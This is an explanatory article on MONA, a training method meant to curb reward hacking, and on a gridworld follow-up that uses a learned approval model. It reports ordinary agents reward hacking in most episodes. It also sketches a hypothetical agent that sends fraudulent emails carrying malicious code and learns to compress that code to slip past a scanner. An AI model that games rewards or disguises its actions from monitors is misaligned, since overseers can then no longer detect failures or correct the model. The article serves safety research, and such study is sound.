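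A little hindsight may be safe even with MONA. In a comment on the post by Farquhar and colleagues, Rohin Shah recommended letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click, which should prevent many careless approvals. In the causal diagram, approval already depends on the state that the action directly affects, so showing the overseer this result creates no path through later steps.

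### A learned model in place of an exact one

The approvals in the gridworld came from an exact calculation, which a real overseer could not supply. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the calculation with an approval model. One classifier predicted the chance that an action belonged to an episode of intended behavior, and another predicted the chance that it belonged to an episode of reward hacking. The approval was the first chance minus the second.

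Heath first confirmed the original contrast using data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, then trained new agents:

| Agent | Episodes with hacking | Episodes with intended behavior | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1,000,000 |
| MONA with exact approval (released data) | 0.0% | 99.9% | About 1,000,000 |
| MONA with a learned approval model (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

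The last row is weak evidence about safety because the agent neither cheated nor succeeded in about 88% of episodes. An agent that can hardly push a box into a hole cannot exploit the camera. No agent in the new experiments had more than 3,072 training steps, and Heath ran most configurations only once. With full training, the agent might learn the task or learn to cheat. Heath presents the experiments as a pilot for finding out which.

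The design also gives the overseer an unusual advantage. Training the second classifier requires examples that someone has already identified as hacking, whereas MONA is meant for cases in which nobody can recognize hacking. A harder test would be to train the approval model only on an overseer's ordinary forecasts.

Lindner told Filan that the original project had aimed for more realistic demonstrations, but that the language models of the time, when used as agents, explored too poorly for training to work. Lindner expected this to be much easier by 2025, but published tests of MONA on larger agents with long tasks still appear to be lacking.

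### What the method costs

A MONA agent will usually earn less observed reward than an ordinary agent because it does not maximize total reward. Whether it also does worse at the intended task depends on how accurately the reward measures success at that task. In the coding experiment, the reward was flawed, and MONA wrote better programs than the ordinary agent. In a game such as Go, where the rule for winning is exact, not propagating later rewards back to earlier actions hurts performance and has no obvious benefit.

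The agent can still surpass its overseer. Suppose the foresight approval of an action is the expected value of the next state if an expert takes over from there. Without discounting, rᴵ + rᴬ is then the expert's Q-value for the action. The policy improvement theorem from reinforcement learning shows that an agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state does at least as well as the expert from every state. It may do better, whereas an imitator can at best equal the expert. If the expert is optimal, so is the agent. The proof assumes that the approvals are exact and measures success by the observed reward.

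It is uncertain how far a MONA agent could surpass the expert. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would have found AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised the best human players. Filan thought professionals took the move seriously once they saw it, and suggested that some AI opening moves would be harder to learn because their merit becomes clear only about ten moves later. Filan proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgments to see how much better than the amateur it could become. Lindner was optimistic about using MONA for research assistants, having often recognized a student's proposal as excellent without being able to think of it first.

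### Choosing the step and the horizon

How well this works also depends on what counts as one step, which could be a mouse click, a reply or an hour of work. In a longer step, the agent can find better strategies without waiting for the overseer's approval, but it also has more room for gaming within that step. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. Lindner added that a step should be too short for the agent to cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not reverse. For an agent doing a day's research, the overseer might judge its approach after an hour instead of waiting for the final result.

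A designer can also keep the steps short and lengthen the horizon. The agent then adds up the immediate rewards of the next few steps and uses the overseer's approval to represent everything after that. Unlike a discount factor, this sets a hard cutoff. With a ten-step horizon, a reward 15 steps away has no weight.

The limit is less firm for the agent's behavior over a whole task. With a horizon of several steps, the agent's current choice depends on its next one, which depends on rewards slightly further away. Farquhar and colleagues expect the effect to be milder than that of ordinary training, but hard to predict.

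### When to use it

Farquhar and colleagues recommended improving monitoring first, rather than using MONA, for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still notice most reward hacking and change the reward before the hacking did serious harm. They wanted to develop MONA before agents became so capable that overseers could no longer detect reward hacking, or so widespread that developers could no longer replace a faulty one.

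Their advice changes if developers use the monitor's output as a training reward. Suppose an agent that has to earn money discovers that it can send fraudulent emails containing malicious code, and a scanner detects the code. If the developers penalize the agent for each alarm and continue ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent gains nothing from compressing the code unless that makes the action look more useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise against full-horizon training on such a reward unless developers can tolerate an agent that hides its reasoning. They also suggest using MONA early wherever even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable.
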